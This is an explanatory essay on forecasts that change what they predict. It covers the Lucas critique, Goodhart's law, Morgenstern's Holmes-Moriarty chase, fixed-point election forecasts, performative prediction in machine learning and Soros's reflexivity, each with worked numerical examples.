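Suppose a household spends 90% of its permanent income and gives each year's income 5% less weight than the previous year's. Its income has changed for both lasting and temporary reasons, so it has learned to treat 43 cents of each extra dollar as permanent. An economist who has studied it will forecast that an extra $1,000 this year will raise its spending by about $387.

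If the government announces that the $1,000 will come every year forever, the household immediately spends another $900 a year. If it announces a single payment, permanent income rises by only $50 and spending by $45. The forecast is $387 either way. An economist who knew the theory could have corrected the forecast, because she would know what the household had been told.

The other example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effect on investment with a method that assumed firms regarded any credit as permanent. But governments fighting a recession use a temporary credit to get firms to buy sooner.

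Lucas used Hall and Jorgenson's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear, so a $100 machine costs a firm $29 a year. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the machine's purchase price and its resale value by a tenth, which saves the firm $2.90 a year. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, when new ones cost $100 again. After $12.60 of interest, the machine has cost $17.60 for the year. If the firm instead buys in a year without a credit, knowing that the credit will return the next year, the machine costs $37.50 for the year, because the credit will reduce its resale value. That is $19.90 more than with the temporary credit, about seven times the saving from a permanent one.

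A tax credit that comes and goes every year is an extreme case. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one year, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the one Hall and Jorgenson had estimated. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and admitted that a more realistic delay would probably lower the ratio somewhat. He also doubted that anyone could work out the effect of the actual credit of 1962, because it was so new that nobody knew what rule the firms thought the government was following.

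Lucas didn't claim the basic idea was new, and he credited Friedman, Muth and the earlier economist Frank Knight. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace a version of it to 1938, when Ragnar Frisch criticised Jan Tinbergen's pioneering models. Frisch distinguished relations that would survive a change elsewhere in the economy from those that only described how several causes had moved together in the past. Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak later discussed the problem but thought that policies rarely changed the economy's structure, whereas Lucas thought every new policy rule did.

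### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a related problem in monetary policy. The Bank had estimated how much money people would hold at a given income and interest rate, and hoped to use this relationship to control the growth of the money supply. In 1971 it dropped its limits on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, and the broad money supply grew much faster than the Bank's equations had implied.

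At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he had meant it as a humorous aside. He would have expected some breakdown after the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but the relations officials had chosen as targets seemed to break down most. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said that his bank's monetary targets had left it, not the reverse.

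Comparing targeted with untargeted measures makes Goodhart's observation more persuasive than a before-and-after comparison would. But officials presumably chose the measures that had fitted best in the past, and some of those had probably fitted well by luck. Those measures would have fitted less well later even if nobody had responded to the targets.

Goodhart's law concerns a measure that somebody is trying to control. If a central bank limits one kind of deposit, banks can offer customers a slightly different kind that the statistics don't count. Spending carries on, but the measure no longer tracks it. This can happen even if nobody changes their forecast of inflation or income. The Lucas critique doesn't require a target, since a new tax rule can change how households spend even if nobody in government is looking at the consumption equation. Lucas also offered a theory that economists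 can sometimes use to calculate the new relation, whereas Goodhart's law is only a warning that the old one will probably fail.

Writers now apply Goodhart's law to school tests, company bonuses and the benchmarks AI developers train towards. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that these wider uses may have made the term ambiguous.

### How large is the effect?

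Lucas called his argument a syllogism. If people choose their behaviour partly in response to the policy regime, a new regime will change the relations that economists estimated under the old one. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves the size of the change open. For a small change of policy from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$, the error from ignoring it is approximately

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} \times \frac{d\theta}{d\lambda} \times (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

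The first term is the effect of the parameter on the outcome, the second is how much people adapt to the rule, and the third is how much the rule changes. If any of them is close to zero, the old model will forecast well enough.

In the Phillips curve example, raising average inflation from 2% to 6% makes the forecast wrong by two points of output if people adapt fully and by one point if they adapt halfway. Raising it only to 2.5% makes the forecast wrong by at most a quarter of a point, an error an economist would struggle to detect in real data.

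Keynesians accepted the logic but denied that it explained the 1970s. Alan Blinder complained that Lucas's supporters had simply assumed that governments chose more inflation, when bad luck with oil and food had mattered much more. In his tests, the Phillips curve fitted again once he allowed for such shocks, and he found no sign that people had started responding differently to past inflation. Klein reported a similar result in 1976. His model produced the usual trade-off after a change in government spending, but higher inflation and higher unemployment together after a rise in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein used another large model to rank the causes of stagflation and put the energy crisis first. He later concluded that changes in policy regime had been a minor source of forecasting errors.

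These replies show that a model doesn't need a change in expectations to produce stagflation. But Klein and Eckstein measured the causes using models with fixed parameters, the practice Lucas objected to. Economists had also added oil and food to many models only after those prices had caused trouble. And oil can't explain why inflation was already 5.5% in 1969 and still above 4% in 1971. The government was spending heavily on the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, so even that earlier rise doesn't prove that officials were deliberately accepting higher inflation to get the lower unemployment a Phillips curve promised.

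Expectations most likely shifted the Phillips curve in the late 1960s, and oil prices were probably the main cause of its breakdown after 1973. The textbook story overstates the case that the forecast defeated itself, because people would have reacted to inflation in the same way whether policymakers' belief in the curve or a war had caused it.

### Looking for the critique in data

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that his critique mattered in practice. They also tested British demand for money and found that the estimated relation held when the variables behind it began to behave differently. It should have changed if people had adapted their behaviour. A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that the support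 for the critique in published studies disappeared once models with doubtful specifications were discounted.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested the solution many economists had adopted in response to the Lucas critique, which was to build models of people who plan ahead and have rational expectations. They used US data from 1966 to 1997 to compare two of these forward-looking models with a backward-looking one, in which inflation and output depend only on their own past and on earlier economic conditions. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its methods to bring inflation down. Truly structural parameters should have been the same before and after that change.

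| Model | Probability of differences this large if the parameters had not changed | Correlation of predicted with actual inflation after 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 35% | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking, simple | less than one in a trillion | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.15% | 0.64 |

The backward-looking model, which should have been most vulnerable to Lucas's criticism, held up best. But when Estrella and Fuhrer used the data to choose the date of the break, they found one in that model too, in 1983, with about a 2% probability that it was due to chance. They concluded that none of the models was stable over the whole period.

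The failure of the forward-looking models doesn't refute Lucas. Economists can model people as planning ahead and still be wrong about what those people want or how they form expectations, in which case the supposedly structural parameters aren't structural. In the simple model, only the averages of inflation and output changed, as in the location shifts that Hendry and Mizon blamed for forecasting failures. It is also unclear how much the policy regime had changed, because one of Estrella and Fuhrer's tests found a shift in the Fed's behaviour in 1979 and another did not.

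In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) examined whether the usual test could detect the critique's effect. He generated data from a model economy in which the critique mattered, then applied the test other economists had used on real data. With samples of realistic size, the test failed to detect the effect. Changes in volatility can also mislead such tests, because many assume that random shocks are equally large before and after a policy change, which was not true of the United States once the Great Moderation began.

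Lindé's result makes the many negative findings much less informative. It doesn't show that the effect is large in reality, because he built the effect into his model. The tests are still consistent with many policy changes being too small, or too little noticed, to spoil an ordinary forecast. They are less reassuring when a government is considering a policy far outside its past experience, because no sample contains the reaction to an untried policy.

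### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Most central banks now try to keep expectations steady by announcing an inflation target, often 2%. The target is partly a self-fulfilling prediction, because firms and workers who believe it set prices and wages consistent with it. Bruegel's *Milton Friedman's "The role of monetary policy"* describes Friedman's natural rate as the basis of this approach, although the economist Olivier Blanchard has asked whether economists should reject the idea of a natural rate.

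The policy faced a severe test after the pandemic. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the most in four decades. That month the economist Lawrence Summers said that controlling inflation would require five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. His estimate was in line with the early 1980s, when unemployment rose above 10% as Volcker's Federal Reserve brought inflation down. This time, inflation fell to 3.0% by June 2023 while unemployment stayed at about 3.6%.

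Lucas's argument offers one explanation. By 1980, Americans had lived through a decade of high inflation and expected more of it. In 2022, surveys found they still expected inflation of only about 3% a year over the longer term. If expectations had stayed low, the Federal Reserve didn't need a deep recession to bring them down, and a relation estimated from the Volcker years would have overstated how much unemployment had to rise to reduce inflation.

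Blinder's argument from the 1970s explains the same figures without requiring any change in how people form expectations. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the pandemic had caused shortages of goods such as cars. As energy got cheaper and the shortages eased, inflation would have fallen anyway. Firms may also have been so short of workers that they could cancel vacancies instead of laying people off.

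Aggregate American data can't separate these explanations, because energy prices and shortages eased in the same months that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Comparing countries might help, since many faced similar energy prices but had different records on inflation. If expectations made the difference, inflation should have lasted longest where people had the least reason to trust the central bank, even after allowing for how much energy each country imported.

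## Holmes, Moriarty and the published election forecast

An economist who expects people to react to her forecast can try to allow for the reaction by adjusting the forecast before publication. But people will then react to the adjusted forecast, so she has to adjust it again, and it isn't obvious that she will ever reach one that stays accurate once published. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist in Vienna, thought she never would. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his 1928 thesis, in which he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. Many economists of the time were eager to apply new statistical methods to the business cycle, but Morgenstern held that statistics and economic theory alone could never make forecasting possible.

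### The train to Dover

In 1935 Morgenstern made a similar argument against economic theory, which often assumed that everyone has perfect foresight when an economy is in equilibrium. His example came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes, fleeing Professor Moriarty, boards a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. As the train leaves, he sees Moriarty on the platform. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and watches Moriarty's train go past.

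A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury and stopped there too, but Holmes could have anticipated that and stayed on the train. Each further step of reasoning reverses the previous answer, so neither man can find the right station by thinking harder. Morgenstern joked that the weaker thinker might as well have surrendered at Victoria Station.

If both men could foresee everything, Moriarty would go wherever Holmes went and Holmes would go wherever Moriarty didn't, which is impossible. Morgenstern concluded that perfect foresight is incompatible with equilibrium. The passages quoted in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) show that he took "perfect" literally, to mean unlimited.

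Hayek remarked in *Economics and Knowledge* (1937) that several attempts to extend equilibrium theory had come down to the question of foresight. His own answer, apparently meant as a reply to Morgenstern, was that people in equilibrium need to be right only about the things their own plans depend on. A baker has to be right about the prices of flour and bread but can be completely wrong about the price of ships. This answers much of Morgenstern's objection, because a baker and a miller can both get what they expected. It doesn't help Holmes and Moriarty, whose plans depend on each other and can't both succeed.

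### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution

Morgenstern returned to the chase with the mathematician John von Neumann in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They scored each outcome from Moriarty's point of view, and Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

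Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes and −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent. If Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover, the score is 0, because the chase isn't over.

Let $q$ be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Holmes's expected loss is $100q - 50(1-q)$ if he goes to Dover and $100(1-q)$ if he gets off at Canterbury. The two are equal when

$$150q - 50 = 100 - 100q, \qquad q = \tfrac{3}{5}$$

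and Holmes then loses 40 on average whatever he does. With any other $q$, he could lose less by picking the right station. The same calculation from Moriarty's side has Holmes getting off early with probability 3/5. The two men end up at the same station with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is 48% dead when his train pulls out.

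This ends the chain of reactions. Both men can know the whole theory, including each other's probabilities, and neither gains by changing his own. A newspaper could report a 60% chance that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, and the report could still be right after both men had read it. If the newspaper reported 80%, Moriarty would go to Canterbury, and Holmes, knowing this, would stay on the train.

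But they can foresee only a probability. Neither man knows which station the other will choose, so Morgenstern's original point still holds. The solution is also a doubtful guide to what two real people would do. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, Holmes does equally well at either station, and his only reason to randomise in the right proportion is that Moriarty might otherwise work out his habits. An outside forecaster would also need to know the scores. If Moriarty lost 100 points instead of 50 when Holmes escaped, each man's 3/5 would become 2/3.

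### Allowing for the readers

Most economic forecasts concern large groups of people who aren't trying to outwit the forecaster. Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecaster can often allow for how such a group will react to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon studied elections.

Suppose wheat growers plant more when they expect a high price, so that a forecast of $P$ dollars a bushel leads to an actual price of $R(P) = 9 - 0.5P$. If an economist forecasts $4, growers plant little and the price is $7. If she forecasts $8, they plant a lot and the price is $5. But if she forecasts $6, the price is $6. The $6 forecast is a fixed point because it is still correct after growers believe it and act on it.

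The proof that a fixed point exists needs few assumptions. Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, and consider the gap $R(P) - P$. When the forecast is 0, the gap can't be negative, because no share is below 0. When the forecast is 1, the gap can't be positive, because no share is above 1. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for at least one forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge. If the pencil never lifts or leaves the square, the line must touch the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal. With several linked variables, such as many prices, the proof requires a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

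Simon's problem was that voters may join the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the likely loser (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and the underdog effect costs her a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%:

$$R(P) = 0.60 - 0.25\,(P - 0.5)$$

A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate gets $0.60 - 0.25 \times 0.10 = 57.5\%$. To be right, the pollster has to solve

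$$P = 0.60 - 0.25\,(P - 0.5), \qquad 1.25P = 0.725, \qquad P = 0.58$$

A forecast of 58% costs her two points, and she gets 58%.

The pollster could also have reached this number by following Morgenstern's chain of reactions. Publishing 60% would lead to a result of 57.5%, publishing 57.5% would lead to about 58.1%, and publishing that would lead to just under 58%. The chain has no last step, but its numbers converge on 58%. They would not converge if the underdog effect were six times as strong, with 1.5 in place of 0.25. The correct forecast would then be 54%, but a pollster who started at 60% and kept changing the forecast to match the last result would get 45%, then 67.5%, then about 34%, moving further from 54% each time.

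Roger Buck missed this difference in 1963, when he took the theorem to mean that a forecaster eventually catches up with the public after a series of failed predictions. In their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called that an "admittedly tempting mistake". They had proved that a correct forecast exists, whether or not anybody could find it by trial and error.

In this example the pollster's naive forecast of 60% was only 2.5 points too high. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a pollster facing such a weak effect might do better to interview more voters than to worry about reflexivity.

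### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the main difficulties of forecasting social events are those of private prediction seems too optimistic, because the forecaster also has to know $R$. As Palacio-Vera points out, $R$ depends on how many people believe the forecast. If only half of the voters in Simon's problem pay attention to polls, the effect is half as strong, and a forecast of 58% leads to a result of 59%. A pollster could in principle estimate the effect from experience, but elections are rare and differ from one another.

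Small mistakes about $R$ can persist. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of the theory by the economist Rothschild, in which a crop's price swings from year to year because growers plant according to the price they expect. Under suitable conditions, a perfect public forecast makes the swings die down until the price reaches equilibrium, but with an imperfect forecast the price never reaches it, whether growers believe the forecast fully or only in part. This may matter less than it appears, since a price can stay close to equilibrium without reaching it.

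Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging about "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. If a group contains enough of them and they learn from their mistakes, it settles into an equilibrium that doesn't depend on what anybody forecast. A forecaster can then publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe her. Her credibility matters much more in a group of "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do. If everybody believes her, her published forecast can be correct even about something she couldn't have predicted in private.

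There may also be several correct forecasts. Suppose a strong bandwagon effect gives a candidate 40% of the vote whenever the published forecast is 45% or lower, 60% whenever it is 55% or higher, and a steadily rising share in between. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% are then all correct, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the others. A pollster who knew how voters would respond could choose the winner by publishing 40% or 60%, and checking his accuracy afterwards would not reveal it.

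The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that votes come in whole numbers, so Simon was wrong to treat them as continuous. In a committee of 11, for example, a candidate might get five votes whenever the forecast gives her a majority and six whenever it doesn't, so no forecast would be correct. The objection is weaker in a large electorate. If the underlying reaction to the forecast is smooth, rounding to whole votes changes the result by at most half a vote, which is too little for a poll to detect.

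A sudden jump in how voters react to a forecast does more damage, and it can happen in an electorate of any size. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home if a forecast gives her more than half of the vote, so that she gets 45% after any such forecast and 55% after any other. No published forecast can then be correct, because the graph of her result against the forecast jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal.

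Aubert also disliked the use of pure mathematics to establish what is possible in society, and thought the proof redundant because pollsters had already published correct forecasts. But the proof responded to Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts were impossible in principle. A pollster's past success might have been luck, and it doesn't explain how a forecast can be correct despite the endless chain of reactions.

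Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, asked whether the theorem extends to a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. In this setting, a forecast only needs to be statistically correct. Jordan found that even this may be impossible in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. This is a serious limitation, because forecasters normally want to use all the data they can get. But the result only covers what can happen in a model, so we can't infer from it how often real forecasters face the problem.

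### Do polls change votes?

How much this matters in elections depends on how strongly voters react to polls. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned members of a diverse national sample to see different figures for public support for three policies, or different probabilities that the policies would pass. The poll figures changed people's own opinions, but the probabilities had no effect. People became less favourable to a policy when they read that few others supported it, but no more favourable when they read that many did.

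Besco (2016) found something similar for candidates in a survey experiment with American citizens. Partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with others. Both results suggest that polls mainly hurt the side that is losing badly. If probabilities have no effect, a forecaster who publishes only a candidate's chance of winning needs to allow for little reaction to the forecast. But the finding about probabilities comes from opinions on policies, and a forecast of near-certain victory might still persuade some people not to vote.

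Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. If both effects occur, the same poll may push some voters towards the leader and others away, so the net shift can be close to zero even though many people have reacted.

Survey answers aren't votes, so historical elections are a useful check. In British general elections between 1885 and 1910, voting was staggered over several days, and people in later constituencies could learn the early results before they voted. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether leaders normally gain or lose ground in this situation. The answer may differ between countries, and between opinion polls and actual votes. Later constituencies may also have differed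 from earlier ones in ways unrelated to the early results.

Researchers disagree about the direction of a published forecast's effect on the vote, so the effect is probably not enormous. In Simon's problem, repeatedly adjusting the forecast for voters' reactions fails to converge only if the vote moves by at least as much as the forecast. Most election forecasters presumably face weaker reactions, and so have only one fixed point (a forecast that remains correct after publication), close to the result they would have predicted privately.

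### Performative prediction

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered one central forecast for a whole market or electorate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where the standard theory assumed that the data stay the same whatever model people use. In the paper's example, a bank makes a separate prediction for each customer. If it predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

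Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once the model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its average error on its own data, which they call its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a single case $z$. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data it generates. A bank that retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back, so this is the machine-learning version of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all, with each rival judged on the data that the rival would have generated.

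Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers. If it predicts a repayment rate of 50% for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second repay. For each percentage point that the bank's prediction for a group is above or below 50%, the group's actual rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction, perhaps because the bank offers better terms to customers it expects to repay.

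The bank uses its records to predict 70% for the first group, which raises actual repayment to 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and repayment rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the first group's numbers approach 75% and the second group's approach 25%. These values are the stable point, where prediction and outcome agree.

But if the bank wants the smallest average squared error, it should predict 83.3% for the first group and 16.7% for the second. The first group's actual rate would then be 76.7%, almost seven points below the prediction, but the bank's average squared error would still be slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The exaggerated predictions push the two groups' actual rates further apart, which makes customers in each group easier to predict.

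Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, in which a model fits the data as they are. They connect steering with the market power of digital platforms. A company that recommends videos to millions of people can improve its predictions by learning what they like or by changing it, and no one can tell which it has done from its accuracy figures alone.

### When retraining settles down

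In practice, companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this leads to a stable point. If $\theta_0$ is the first model, $\theta_k$ the model after $k$ rounds and $\theta_{PS}$ the stable one, then

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

The bars denote the distance between two models' settings. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit, and $\beta$ limits how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings. If $\varepsilon\beta$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the fraction is below one, so the distance shrinks towards zero with each round. In the loan example, it falls from five points to one and then to a fifth of a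 point.

The fraction corresponds to the strength of the underdog effect in Simon's problem. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is always one minus the prediction, a model that starts at 100% will next predict 0%, then 100% again, although 50% would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the error function curves sharply enough, stable and optimal models are close together, so a bank that retrains until its model is stable loses little.

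A model that swings back and forth does better if its owner averages over past rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on the last two rounds, instead of only the latest, extends the convergence guarantee to reactions up to a third stronger, by its measure of sensitivity. Using two rounds gives the best bound, and using more than five gives a narrower guarantee than using one.

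All of this assumes that people react to a model in the same way each time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the basic theory treats people's response to every model as if it were the first anyone had used. But customers learn, and someone a bank has refused three times will probably behave differently than she did after the first refusal. Other researchers have extended the theory to cases where the past matters. Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why an optimal model is much harder to identify than a stable one. A company can check stability with data it already has, but to check optimality it must know how people would react to models it has never used.

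The owner of a model doesn't always want it to be accurate, either. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, and hope the predictions turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them and prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment. The first model looks less accurate the more readmissions staff prevent, like a crisis alarm that regulators act on, while the second may look more accurate because of deaths it helped to cause.

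Fybish and Susnjak also separate changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway. If a hospital's patients get older, a model would become less accurate even if nobody used it. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have reacted to a model's predictions.

### Forecasts drawn at random

The fixed-point theorem doesn't apply when outcomes jump, as they do when complacent supporters stay at home after any forecast above 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be correct in a weaker sense by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the pollster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50.1%. The candidate gets 55% after the first forecast and 45% after the second, so over many elections the average forecast and the average result are both 50%.

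Perdomo's theorem is much more general than this. The forecaster chooses a set of tests in advance, such as whether forecasts are right on average for young people or for poor people. An algorithm then makes forecasts over many rounds, adjusting its rule in response to the outcomes. Afterwards, the forecaster uses the rule from a randomly chosen round for each new case. The errors on all the tests shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves them. People can react to the forecasts in any way, provided that outcomes stay within fixed limits and the reactions don't change over time.

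This answers Morgenstern for a school district that makes thousands of similar predictions a year. It helps much less with a general election or a financial crisis, because the forecaster doesn't get a thousand rounds to learn from. The forecasts can also pass every test and still be useless, like those of the coin-tossing pollster, who is about five points out every time.

Perdomo proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes even when much better ones are available. Suppose the probability of an event always equals whatever probability the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but it is no better than a coin toss. A forecast of 0% is just as well calibrated and never wrong, because the event never happens. A forecaster who aims only for calibration has no reason to prefer the 0% forecast,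 though if the event is a bank failure, the depositors presumably would.

### Two forecasts in place of one

A conditional forecast avoids part of the problem. A bank could predict how likely a customer is to default at each interest rate and then choose the rate, so that its choice no longer makes the prediction wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this is possible, using an epidemic as their main example.

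Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that there will soon be many cases of Covid-19. The government orders social distancing if that probability is above 50%, and the order always prevents the outbreak. If the forecaster publishes 90%, the government acts and there are few cases. If she publishes 10%, it does nothing and there are many. She can't publish an accurate probability, because any forecast above 50% should have been 0% and any other forecast should have been 100%.

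She can instead publish two forecasts, a 100% chance of many cases without the order and a 0% chance with it. The government compares them and orders distancing, and there are few cases. Both forecasts are correct, although nobody will ever see what would have happened without the order. The UN's climate panel does something similar when it publishes future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

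Boeken and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed to work only if, once we know what the government did, the forecast makes no further difference to the number of cases. This condition can fail in two ways. People may read the 100% figure and stay at home before the government has decided anything, preventing the outbreak even without an order. Or a hidden factor may influence both the government and the epidemic. If ministers order distancing after a reassuring forecast, they have probably seen alarming figures from hospitals, so cases may be higher under that order than under one prompted by the forecast alone.

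The forecaster can deal with the first difficulty by adding people's own behaviour to the conditions. But three yes-or-no conditions require eight forecasts, and a hospital manager ordering beds wants a single forecast of what will happen. Some Covid-19 forecasters compromised instead by predicting only a short time ahead, before new policies would have much effect.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new reason to lie, because people can check only the forecast for the policy that the government chose. Suppose an outbreak is certain without distancing and has a 50% chance with it. A common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the result (1 if the outbreak happens, 0 if it doesn't). If she is honest, the government orders distancing, and she loses 0.25 whatever happens. If she claims that an outbreak is certain with distancing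 and 99% likely without it, the government doesn't order distancing. The outbreak comes and she loses only 0.0001, although distancing would have halved the risk.

Boeken and colleagues show that, when the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice, paying the forecaster differently removes this temptation. The payment should depend on how well things turn out for the government, plus a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. The government would then have to say in advance how it weighs fewer cases against the harms of distancing, which may be harder than forecasting the epidemic.

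## Soros's reflexivity and the fall of sterling in 1992

Since 1954, economists have mostly looked for forecasts that stay correct after people react to them. George Soros, who became rich running a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients), thinks financial markets rarely settle at a point where forecasts stay correct in this way, and sometimes move steadily away from it. He set out this theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In 1992 he made about $1 billion by betting against the pound, so the pound's fall is a natural case for trying out the theory.

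### The two functions

Soros begins with fallibility, the principle that people never perfectly understand a situation they are taking part in. They try both to understand the situation, which he calls the cognitive function of thinking, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. The situation therefore shapes their views and is shaped by them. In *The Soros Lectures* (2010), he gives the example of the statement "This is a revolutionary moment". Whether it is true depends on what people do after hearing it, whereas "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes.

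*The Alchemy of Finance* expresses this as a pair of equations:

$$y = f(x), \qquad x = \varphi(y)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ is what people think of it, $f$ is the cognitive function and $\varphi$ is the manipulative one. Substituting one function into the other gives $y = f(\varphi(y))$. Soros argued that neither function has an independent variable to fix its value, so the result is endless change instead of equilibrium.

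This doesn't follow mathematically, because two equations in two unknowns often have a solution, and $y = f(\varphi(y))$ is just the condition for a fixed point. According to The New York Review of Books, Robert Solow doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations. The magazine said Solow had a point, but suggested that Soros's main offence was to challenge economists in their own field.

Much of the argument still holds because investors are fallible. Suppose a company is worth $x = 40 + 0.6y$, where $y$ is what investors think it is worth, because confident investors let it raise money cheaply. If they judge it correctly, $y = x$ and both are 100. If they always overrate it by 10, then $y = x + 10$, which gives $x = 115$ and $y = 125$. An analyst who still valued the company at 100 would be 15 too low, which is further off than the investors, who are 10 too high. Calculating these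 values requires assuming the size of the investors' error, which the equations don't determine.

If the company's value reacts strongly enough to investors' views, it can also move further and further from its fixed point, as the pollster's corrections did under a very strong underdog effect. Soros calls this positive feedback. Negative feedback brings views and reality closer together, and he regards equilibrium as an extreme case of it. In *The Theory of Reflexivity* (1994), a speech to economists in Washington, Soros conceded that his book had overstated the theory's reach. Reflexivity in his narrower sense occurs only intermittently, when mistaken views change the "fundamentals" that prices are supposed to reflect, such as a company's earnings.

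### The conglomerate boom

Soros's favourite example is the American boom of the late 1960s in conglomerates, companies that grew by buying unrelated businesses. Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 a share. Investors expect fast growth, so they pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. The conglomerate then buys a dull manufacturer that also earns $10 million but is priced at only 10 times earnings, or $100 million. It pays with 3.33 million new shares. It now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share.

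Earnings per share have risen by 50% although neither business has sold more. If investors see this as the growth they expected and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the conglomerate can buy the next company with fewer shares.

The conglomerate's high share price raised its earnings per share, even though the two companies' combined earnings stayed at $20 million. This gain came mostly at the expense of the manufacturer's former owners. If investors later pay only 10 times earnings, the shares those owners accepted as worth $100 million will be worth $50 million. The conglomerate's original shareholders will have gained the $50 million those owners lost, because each original share will be worth $15 instead of the $10 it would have been worth without the acquisition.

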